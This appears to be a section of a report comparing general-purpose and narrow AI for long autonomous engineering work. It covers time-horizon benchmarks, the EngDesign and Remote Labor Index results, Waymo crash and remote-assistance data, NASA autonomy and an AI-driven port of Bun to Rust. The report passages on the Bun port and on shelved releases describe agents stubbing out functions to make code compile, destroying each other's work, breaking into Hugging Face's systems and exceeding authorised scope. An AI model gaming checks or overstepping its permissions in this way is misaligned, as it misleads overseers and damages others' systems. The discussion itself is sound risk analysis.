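In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyze METR's data. They note that METR's chart ends with Mythos, and they question whether equal steps on the chart represent equal progress. For AI systems, tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard as tasks that take them 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to move from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows how difficulty relates to length for tasks of several weeks, so an engineer can't just extend the line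 to the time a bridge project takes.

### Messier tasks

METR's tasks have clear instructions and are scored automatically. To find out how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as novelty, limited resources and an environment that changes during the work. Several of these factors resemble the conditions that Hein and Baxter expect a Founder to face.

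Among tasks of the same length, agents did worse on the messier ones. But they improved at a similar rate on messy and clean tasks, and Kwa and colleagues found no sign of a plateau on the messy ones. This is evidence against the idea that general-purpose models improve only where everything is neatly specified, though it is limited because even the messiest tasks in the collection were scored automatically. METR reports from later work that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result.

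Kwa and colleagues also read the records of 63 failed attempts. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of GPT-4's 31 failures but only 2 of the 32 by o1, a later model. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early, though the tasks it failed were harder than GPT-4's. Agents still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to look for relevant information. The owner of the flooded cellar has both problems, since the cause is underground and the next flood, which would test any repair, may be a year away.

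Software is only one kind of engineering. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the analysis to other areas, including self-driving and computer use. METR found that horizons in these areas grew at similar rates but differed greatly in length, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. We therefore can't reliably infer the horizon for pipework from a 16-hour horizon in programming.

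### Designs that run in a simulator

*Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces EngDesign, a test that covers more of engineering, with 101 design tasks from nine fields. Many designs can satisfy the same requirements, so the researchers scored answers with simulations rather than by comparing them with a model solution.

Suppose the task is to design a controller that keeps a stirred tank at the right temperature. The model receives the requirements and returns the controller's settings in a fixed format. A script extracts them, simulates the controller, and checks measures such as how quickly the temperature settles and how far it overshoots. The design passes only if it meets every requirement, but a design that fails can still earn some points on a 100-point scale.

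OpenAI's o3 had the best overall pass rate of the 12 models, at 34.4%. The table shows results by field, leaving out two DeepSeek models that attempted only the tasks without images:

| Field | Tasks | Pass rate of o3 | Best pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics | 10 | 63.3% | 69.0% |
| Structural design | 13 | 30.8% | 50.0% |
| Digital hardware | 17 | 20.5% | 47.2% |
| Signal processing | 18 | 41.2% | 41.2% |
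| Computer architecture | 5 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Operating systems | 8 | 25.0% | 37.5% |
| Control systems | 18 | 35.2% | 35.2% |
| Mechanical systems | 7 | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| Analog circuits | 5 | 0% | 0% |

Much stronger models have appeared since, so the scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do. The differences between fields are more informative, although some fields have only a few tasks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model in structural design, where it passed half the time, but it passed none of the mechanical tasks and was not the best overall.

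Guo and colleagues also let four models revise their designs after seeing the simulation results. On a subset of 71 tasks, o3's pass rate rose to almost 60% after ten rounds, but the models still failed every analog circuit. Revising is closer to how engineers work, and the improvement shows that a single attempt understates what a model can design with a simulator.

EngDesign's tasks can be solved in many ways, but their requirements are fixed. Before accepting a task, the team had a language model check whether the description contained enough information to solve it, and asked the contributor to supply whatever was missing. The flooded cellar problem would have failed this check. EngDesign therefore tests whether a model can meet a specification, which is a large part of engineering, but not whether it can write one.

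### Full and partial credit

An agent can do most of a long task correctly and still fail it, so the scoring rule has a large effect on the result. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents' computer use, has tasks that take an agent more than 250 steps on average. Most of them require information from at least two applications. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports a median human time of about 1.6 hours for its 108 workflows, and lists failures to track constraints and verify results among the problems it reveals.

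Anthropic's Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of these workflows in full. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6%, but that figure gives partial credit, so the two scores are not comparable. An agent could earn 72.6% by finishing about three quarters of the workflows and making no progress on the rest, or by doing about three quarters of every workflow and finishing none. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that the model sets a new frontier in computer use. That may well be true, but measuring its lead would require both kinds of score for both models.

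Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which tests agents on professional work in 55 industries, reports both pass rates and partial-credit scores. Astra passed 42.6% of the tasks and scored 73.1% with partial credit. If a pass means full marks, Astra averaged about 53% on the tasks it failed. Partial credit is useful for tracking progress, and a person can sometimes finish what an agent started. But it can hide a fatal failure in one part, as Hein and Baxter's metric can.

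### Work for paying clients

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 240 freelance projects, most of which clients had already paid for. The projects include architecture, product design, animation and data analysis, and the median one took a professional 11.5 hours. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and it succeeds if people judge that a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

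The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects in 2025. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the scores from July 2026:

| Model | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 15.8% |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 6.3% |

The organisers had also improved the harness. Agents could now operate more than 30 professional programs, and a separate critic agent inspected the work and sent it back for revision. The spending limit per project rose from $30 to $50, or to $150 for Fable 5. Some of the increase may therefore come from better tools and larger budgets.

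There is no published score for design or architecture alone, only examples. In one, the client supplied a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements, and wanted an accurate plan, furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. Fable 5 produced the best plan and 3D model of the three agents, but the Center for AI Safety says a client would not accept its work as finished. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of the bathroom made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures, so a builder would have no usable design to work from.

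Someone has to catch these failures, and an automated judge was bad at it. The organisers had adjusted the judge to match human verdicts on older AI models' work, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed only 6.3%. To check a 3D model properly, a judge must open it in the right program and inspect the geometry, and that kind of work is also hard for the agents. Testing whether a client would be satisfied is also much harder than testing for a leak.

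Longer projects in this collection were no harder for the agents than shorter ones, so METR's method doesn't apply to it. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art and programming work that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. The hours in a project plan may therefore be a poor guide to which jobs an engineer can hand over to an agent.

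The index's tasks are closer to ordinary commissions than EngDesign's, and scoring them relies more on human judgement. It still excludes physical work, projects that involve talking to the client, and work whose results take time to evaluate. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) concludes that the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could do a whole job. Being unable to ask what the client meant changes an architect's task and often makes it harder, but the organisers chose briefs with enough information that nobody would need to ask.

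### Questions without a known answer

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) removed more of the preparation. They gave agents running on Opus 4.8 the central questions of two AI papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results.

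The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. The engineering was software work, and the agents did it well enough that the remaining obstacle was the research itself, where nobody had told them which experiments would settle the question.

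Two papers are a very small sample, and the standard was high. The authors had also spent a long time on their own approach and may have been hard to convince of another. A fairer test of what the agents lack would give the same questions and six days to capable researchers who were new to them, since many of those researchers might fail too.

In *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of its own staff's work, OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over six months, however, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

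This is compatible with a time horizon of 16 hours or more, because the agents in METR's tests work on self-contained problems, while a researcher's request depends on a larger project about which the agent has only partial information. An intervention also doesn't prove that the agent would have failed. The researcher may have noticed a mistake, changed her mind, or wanted the result sooner. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded and left out the unclear cases, so the figure is approximate. The company adds that people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue, so the agents' tasks were at least partly bounded before they started.

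### Why the agents fail

An agent may fail because it is unreliable, because it lacks knowledge of the field, or because it lacks a general ability such as working out what a vague problem requires. An unreliable agent can try again if something rejects its bad attempts, and one that lacks knowledge might consult a specialised system. Neither remedy helps much if the agent can't work out what the problem requires.

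Repeated attempts help separate bad luck from the other causes. METR describes a GPT-5 agent with a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian find the same pattern across models. When an agent attempted the same task several times, all the results agreed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if each attempt were an independent draw from the fitted curve.

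So a success rate of 50% often reflects a mixture of tasks the agent can do and tasks it can't. An engineer who could tell them apart beforehand could rely on the agent much more than its time horizon suggests. If the engineer can't, running the agent three times and comparing the answers will help little, because the agent is likely to make the same mistake each time.

EngDesign supports the same conclusion. Of the tasks that o3 passed at least once in three attempts, it passed 61% on all three. Together with its overall pass rate, this implies that more than four in five of its failed attempts were on tasks it never passed. Three failed attempts don't prove that a model can't do a task, and feedback from the simulator helped o3 with many of these tasks. It often seems to have known enough to fix a design once it learned which requirement the design had missed.

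Guo and colleagues also classified the failures of three models by hand. Gaps in knowledge and violations of stated requirements made up 55% to 67% of the errors, and calculation mistakes at most 9%. The complete failure on analog circuits, even after ten rounds of feedback, looks like missing knowledge, which a specialised system might supply. Violations of stated requirements are harder to interpret, because the model may have overlooked a requirement or been unable to satisfy it along with the others.

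Many failures in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* had more ordinary causes. Among the agents tested at its launch, 35.7% of failed projects were incomplete, 17.6% had technical faults such as corrupt or empty files, and 14.8% had inconsistent parts, such as a house that changed shape between views. Better tools or a simple check could prevent an empty file. To keep a house the same in every drawing, the agent must keep track of the whole design, which is closer to what Ngo thought bounded services would find difficult. Ratings of what each project demands, like those in ADeLe, could help distinguish these cases, but the published failure categories only describe what was wrong with the result.

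The two research questions are where the agents most plausibly lacked a general ability, because they had working software, ample time and presumably a good knowledge of AI. A specialised system would also be hardest to build for these questions. An engineer can commission a specialised system for analog circuits because the requirements for a circuit are clear, but for the research questions she would first have to know which experiments the system should run.

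## Field records: vehicles, spacecraft and software projects

Failures in driverless cars, spacecraft and widely used software have much worse consequences than a failed benchmark task, which wastes some computing time. These systems also often operate in conditions that nobody can fully specify in advance. Most of the AI systems with a long record in these settings are narrow, and people help nearly all of them in some way.

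### A driver for five cities

Waymo runs driverless taxis. Its driving system combines data from cameras, radar and laser sensors with detailed maps, predicts what other road users will do, and chooses a path. Waymo wrote in December 2025 that a vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini interprets rare scenes, such as a burning car, and that a separate layer checks each path. The system can only drive, but part of its knowledge comes from a general-purpose model.

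Waymo's cars are at Level 4 on the scale of SAE International, an engineering body, which means they can drive without supervision under certain conditions. A Level 5 car could do so under all conditions, but none exists yet, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a report from IIHS, an American road-safety institute.

Waymo publishes crash figures for ordinary streets in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. None of these areas gets much snow, and the figures leave out freeways, where the cars have driven too little for a comparison. By the end of June 2026 they had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver:

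| Kind of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The human figures come from police records and traffic counts for the same areas, weighted toward the districts where Waymo drives most. For crashes with any injury, Waymo adds an estimate of unreported crashes to the human figures. Its fleet drives about ten miles per ride, so it has roughly one injury crash in 150,000 rides, whoever was at fault. A narrow system can therefore fail very rarely in city traffic, where no two trips are quite the same.

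Waymo's injury crash rate also varies less between cities than human drivers' rate does. Human drivers have 3.4 times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix, while Waymo's highest rate, in Los Angeles, is only about 1.7 times its lowest, in Austin. Streets that are dangerous for human drivers don't seem to be especially dangerous for the system, at least in the areas Waymo has chosen.

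### How well the comparison holds up

Waymo's researchers have published peer-reviewed versions of this comparison. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano and colleagues, covers 56.7 million miles. The largest reduction, 96%, was in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. A newer study, described by Awan (2026) in *Waymo research*, covers 127 million miles and matches Waymo and human driving by hour and weekday as well as place. It estimates that Waymo's cars had 359 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. More than half of that difference, 189 crashes, was between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m., when more people drive tired or drunk.

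Part of Waymo's advantage thus comes from comparing it with human drivers who include the impaired and inattentive. Nobody can yet say how it compares with drivers who are always sober and attentive because, as Waymo notes, there are no good figures for how many miles such drivers cover.

IIHS independently analyzed about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. It counted the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police and found 64, which is 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, while in Austin Waymo's rate was 4% higher, though the sample there was small. The overall reduction is smaller than those Waymo reported, mainly because IIHS included many crashes without injuries. For injury crashes alone, IIHS found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's figure.

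Insurance claims show a similar pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent car models.

One objection is that driverless cars are often empty, so they have no occupants to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, calculates that 52% of the driverless vehicles in crashes reported to the US government were empty. In his comparison, someone was hurt in 28% of crashes involving driverless vehicles and 66% of those involving human drivers. The share was 44% for driverless vehicles with passengers, so the empty ones account for about 42% of the gap. Crashes in which airbags inflated are a check on Waymo's figures, because airbags inflate whether or not anyone is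 inside. These crashes fell by as much as crashes with injuries.

Jang also finds that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles hit someone else about 12 times for every 100 times that someone hits them. A car can do little to avoid being hit from behind, which may be why Waymo's rear-end injury crashes have fallen by only 48%.

Another narrow driving system is far worse. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system, in simulation and on a test track. The system had 6 of the 14 competencies tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. Both systems only drive, so generality doesn't explain the difference between them.

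Even Waymo's mileage is too small to show how often its cars kill people, which is the usual problem with verifying a system by trials. A record of 271 million miles without a fatal crash would show only that the rate of fatal crashes was below about 1.1 per 100 million miles, and the US average is a little over one road death per 100 million miles.

### The people who answer questions

A Waymo car can send a question to a human when a scene is ambiguous. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that these remote assistance agents work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. Waymo says the agents advise the car and don't steer it. Only a US-based response team can move a stopped vehicle.

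Waymo (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, which drive more than four million miles a week. These figures don't show how much help the cars need. They work out to about 340 miles of driving per hour for each agent. If the agents were constantly busy and each question took one minute to answer, they could be answering one every six miles, or more than once per ride. If they spend most of their shifts waiting, the cars may need help on only a few rides in a hundred.

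In February 2026, the American senator Edward Markey asked seven companies for figures of this kind. In his letter to Waymo, he complained that companies had said little about how often their remote staff must step in (Senator Markey's office, 2026). Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, replied that its staff cannot drive a truck remotely, and that the truck acts on a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so (replies published by Senator Markey's office). In this arrangement, a person interprets the scene, but the narrow system still determines whether it can safely act on that interpretation.

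On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic lights across much of the city, and a number of Waymo's cars stopped in the road and added to the traffic jams. Waymo later said that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop and had crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes request confirmation from an agent first, and there were so many requests at once that the responses were delayed. Waymo temporarily suspended its service.

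Planners usually assume that calls for help arrive independently, but during the power cut they did not. If 700 cars each ask a one-minute question at the same moment, 70 agents need ten minutes to answer them all. Safe stopping had a similar flaw, because a single stopped taxi is only a nuisance, while dozens stopped at the junctions of a city without traffic lights can hold up an ambulance.

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. In late 2025, Austin's school district reported about 20 cases in which Waymo's cars had driven past a bus in this state, including some after the company had changed its software. In December Waymo issued a recall for about 3,000 cars, which was in effect a software update. Press reports link at least one of the Austin incidents to a remote agent, so having a human available did not guarantee that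 the cars would stop.

Waymo's system failed to handle a stopped school bus correctly, though the situation is foreseeable and every driving manual covers it. Such failures don't appear in crash statistics unless the car hits someone.

This record could mean that a narrow system has mastered an open setting, or that restricted areas and human helpers supply the generality it lacks. Remote agents can't explain the low crash rate. If a child runs into the road, the car has perhaps a second to brake, which is too little time for an agent in Arizona to answer a question. The cars handle such surprises by themselves, and they must have met a great many in 271 million miles. But most were probably variations of a few situations, such as a pedestrian or vehicle in an unexpected place, and braking is the right response to a large share of them.

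People contribute more when the car has to work out what is going on, as it did when the lights went out. They also draw the maps, decide which cities and streets are suitable, and revise the software after a failure. Without them, the system can keep its passengers safe for a while, but it could hardly run a taxi service for long. This supports the case for narrow AI in work near a staffed office, which includes most engineering on Earth.

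### Spacecraft

Help from Earth takes minutes or hours to reach a distant spacecraft, so NASA has worked on autonomy for decades. In May 1999, it let a program called Remote Agent control Deep Space 1, a probe nearly 100 million kilometres away. Operators gave the program goals instead of a detailed list of commands. One component made a plan, a second carried it out, and a third compared sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft to diagnose faults. Remote Agent was narrow AI with some of the independence that Hein and Baxter's Explorer would need.

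The program handled several faults that NASA simulated, including a thruster stuck shut. But about a day into the experiment, it failed to switch off the ion engine on schedule. Two parts of its software had happened to run in an order that left one waiting for a signal that would never come. Ground tests had not revealed this error. Two years earlier, NASA researchers had found errors of the same kind by analysing part of the code mathematically, but this one was in a part they hadn't analysed.

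Engineers on the ground noticed that the engine was still running, stopped the experiment and found the cause. They then designed a shorter test, in which Remote Agent achieved the remaining objectives.

The program could diagnose a faulty thruster because it had a model of the thrusters, but without a model of mistakes in its own code, it could not recognise this one. The engineers supplied the general ability in this case. A more general program might have noticed that the engine was still on, but it would also have had more code in which such an error could go unnoticed.

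The Mars rover Perseverance, which landed in 2021, routinely uses autonomy. Its navigation program, AutoNav, builds a three-dimensional map of the ground from camera images as the rover drives, checks possible paths for rocks and steep slopes, and chooses one. *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023) reports that AutoNav evaluated 88% of the 17.7 kilometres driven in the first Martian year. The longest stretch without human review was about 700 metres. People still decide where the rover should go and what it should study.

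In December 2025, a general-purpose model took over part of the human planners' work. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory gave Anthropic's Claude images from orbit and data on the slope of the ground, and Claude planned a route as a series of waypoints. The engineers reviewed the route and ran the commands through a digital replica of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables before sending them to Mars. According to Anthropic, the engineers' changes were minor and were prompted partly by photographs from the rover that showed sand ripples Claude had not seen. The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

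As with AlphaEvolve, a general-purpose model made a proposal and something more predictable checked it. But the two drives made up about 1% of the distance the rover had covered by then, and people carefully checked the model's plans before the rover carried them out. The drives show that this arrangement works, but not how often an unchecked plan would have endangered the rover.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

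Claude also did most of the work in a much larger project. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser, has more than 22 million monthly downloads. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a programming language in which programmers must release unneeded memory themselves. Mistakes in doing so kept causing leaks and crashes. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many such mistakes before the program runs.

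In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate all 535,496 lines of Bun's Zig code into Rust in 11 days. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. At list prices, the model's work would have cost about $165,000.

Three engineers work around 6,000 hours in a year, several hundred times 16 hours, the longest time horizon METR's tasks can measure. The project was feasible because Sumner could split it into thousands of small tasks, and because two things that already existed defined a correct result for the agents.

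The first was the Zig program, which served as a complete specification, so nobody had to ask a client what a function should do. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's typical constructions in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide. A second document recorded how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. Sumner read both and tried the procedure on 3 files before starting on all 1,448.

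The second was Bun's test suite. The tests were written in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so they worked unchanged on the new version. On Linux there were 60,624 tests, with almost 1.4 million checks.

Sumner ran about 50 workflows, with up to 64 copies of Claude at a time. In a typical workflow, one copy wrote code, two others looked for faults, and a fourth corrected them. The reviewers saw the code but not the author's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. After all the files had gone through this process, nothing worked yet. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which became the next tasks, followed by the failing tests. Within two days of the first full test run, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version once every test passed on all six platforms.

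Sumner was the kind of overseer Drexler's critics had in mind. He had little to do with individual lines of code, but he watched the process and changed it when it went wrong. He once asked the agents to get everything to compile, and they did so by replacing difficult functions with empty placeholders. He noticed and tightened the reviewers' instructions.

Sumner reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs, uses less memory and runs 2% to 5% faster. The translation also introduced 19 known faults that the tests did not catch, all since repaired. In one case, a check in the Zig code also added a file to a list. Rust leaves checks of that type out of the version users receive, so the file was never added and a feature broke for users, although it still worked for the developers.

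Sumner is not a neutral witness, because he works for Anthropic, which owns both Bun and the model. Willison (2026) independently confirmed that Anthropic's coding program, Claude Code, runs on the Rust version, apparently on millions of devices. He also noted on 19 July that the Rust version had not yet had its own full release. Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, is critical of how Bun was developed. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) recalls that Sumner used to take on problems he wasn't yet equipped to solve, and that the resulting engineering was mediocre. A faithful translation would preserve any weaknesses in the design, and at least one error from the Zig version carried over and later caused crashes. A count of faults by someone outside the company, after a year of ordinary use, would be much better evidence of quality than Sumner's or Kelley's account.

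The port shows that a project can be huge and still almost entirely bounded. A team designing a new kind of program has no old version to imitate and has to write the tests as it goes, so the port's 11 days are of little use for estimating how long its work would take.

### The price of being able to do more

Some of the trouble with the port arose because the agents could run almost any command on the machine. About two minutes after Sumner started the full translation, one agent set aside all unsaved changes, another brought them back, and then a command discarded everything that wasn't yet in the project's history. The agents were unintentionally destroying each other's work, so Sumner banned the commands responsible. Later, when the tests were close to exhausting the machine's resources, he had the operating system enforce limits because instructing the agents was not enough.

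AutoNav can choose a bad path, but it has no action that would delete a colleague's files. Each additional kind of action makes many new sequences possible. With 10 actions available at each step, there are 100,000 sequences of five steps, and with 100 actions there are 10 billion. Testers can try only a tiny share of those 10 billion. Most of the untried sequences do nothing interesting, but an agent looks for sequences that achieve its goal, and it may find some that its owner would have forbidden if she had thought of them.

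This has happened on a larger scale. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a general-purpose model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). A model may be capable enough for a job but unfit for it because nobody can rely on it to do only that job. Hein and Baxter treat a low tolerance for failure as a reason to want broad capabilities, but it can also be a reason to avoid them.

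Engineers can limit an agent's permissions, but this takes away some of the flexibility they wanted from a general-purpose system. They lose little when the job needs only a narrow output. Claude could only propose waypoints for the rover, so a mistake would at worst have produced a bad route for the engineers to reject. A Founder would need permission to dig, build, and alter the air supply, often without anyone to approve each step.

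### Which projects leave a record

People chose the jobs that all these systems worked on. Waymo opened in cities with mild weather, and NASA chose a low-risk period of the mission for Remote Agent. Sumner didn't expect the port to succeed when he began, but he planned to spend only a week on it. If it had failed, he would have gone back to fixing bugs in Zig, and few people would have heard about it. The success rate among published projects is therefore likely to be much higher than the rate among all the projects people try or consider trying.

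The companies also control much of what outsiders can learn. IIHS found that vehicles from Cruise, a former competitor of Waymo, were involved in 50 crashes serious enough to report to the police, and vehicles from Amazon's Zoox in 10. It couldn't calculate a crash rate for either company, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. The companies also write the descriptions of their own crashes. Jang used a language model to classify, from these descriptions, which vehicle had hit the other. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had hit the other in 26 crashes, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only 7 of them.

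Information about human help is even harder to get. A March 2026 report by Senator Markey's office criticises driverless-car companies for disclosing too little about their remote staff. Markey had asked how often vehicles request assistance per mile or per trip, and how often the staff's response changes what the vehicle does. Engineers would need the same two figures for any autonomous system before sending it somewhere without helpers. A car that requests help once in 10,000 miles could have the same crash rate as one that requests it on every trip, but only the first would be much use where no one is available to help.
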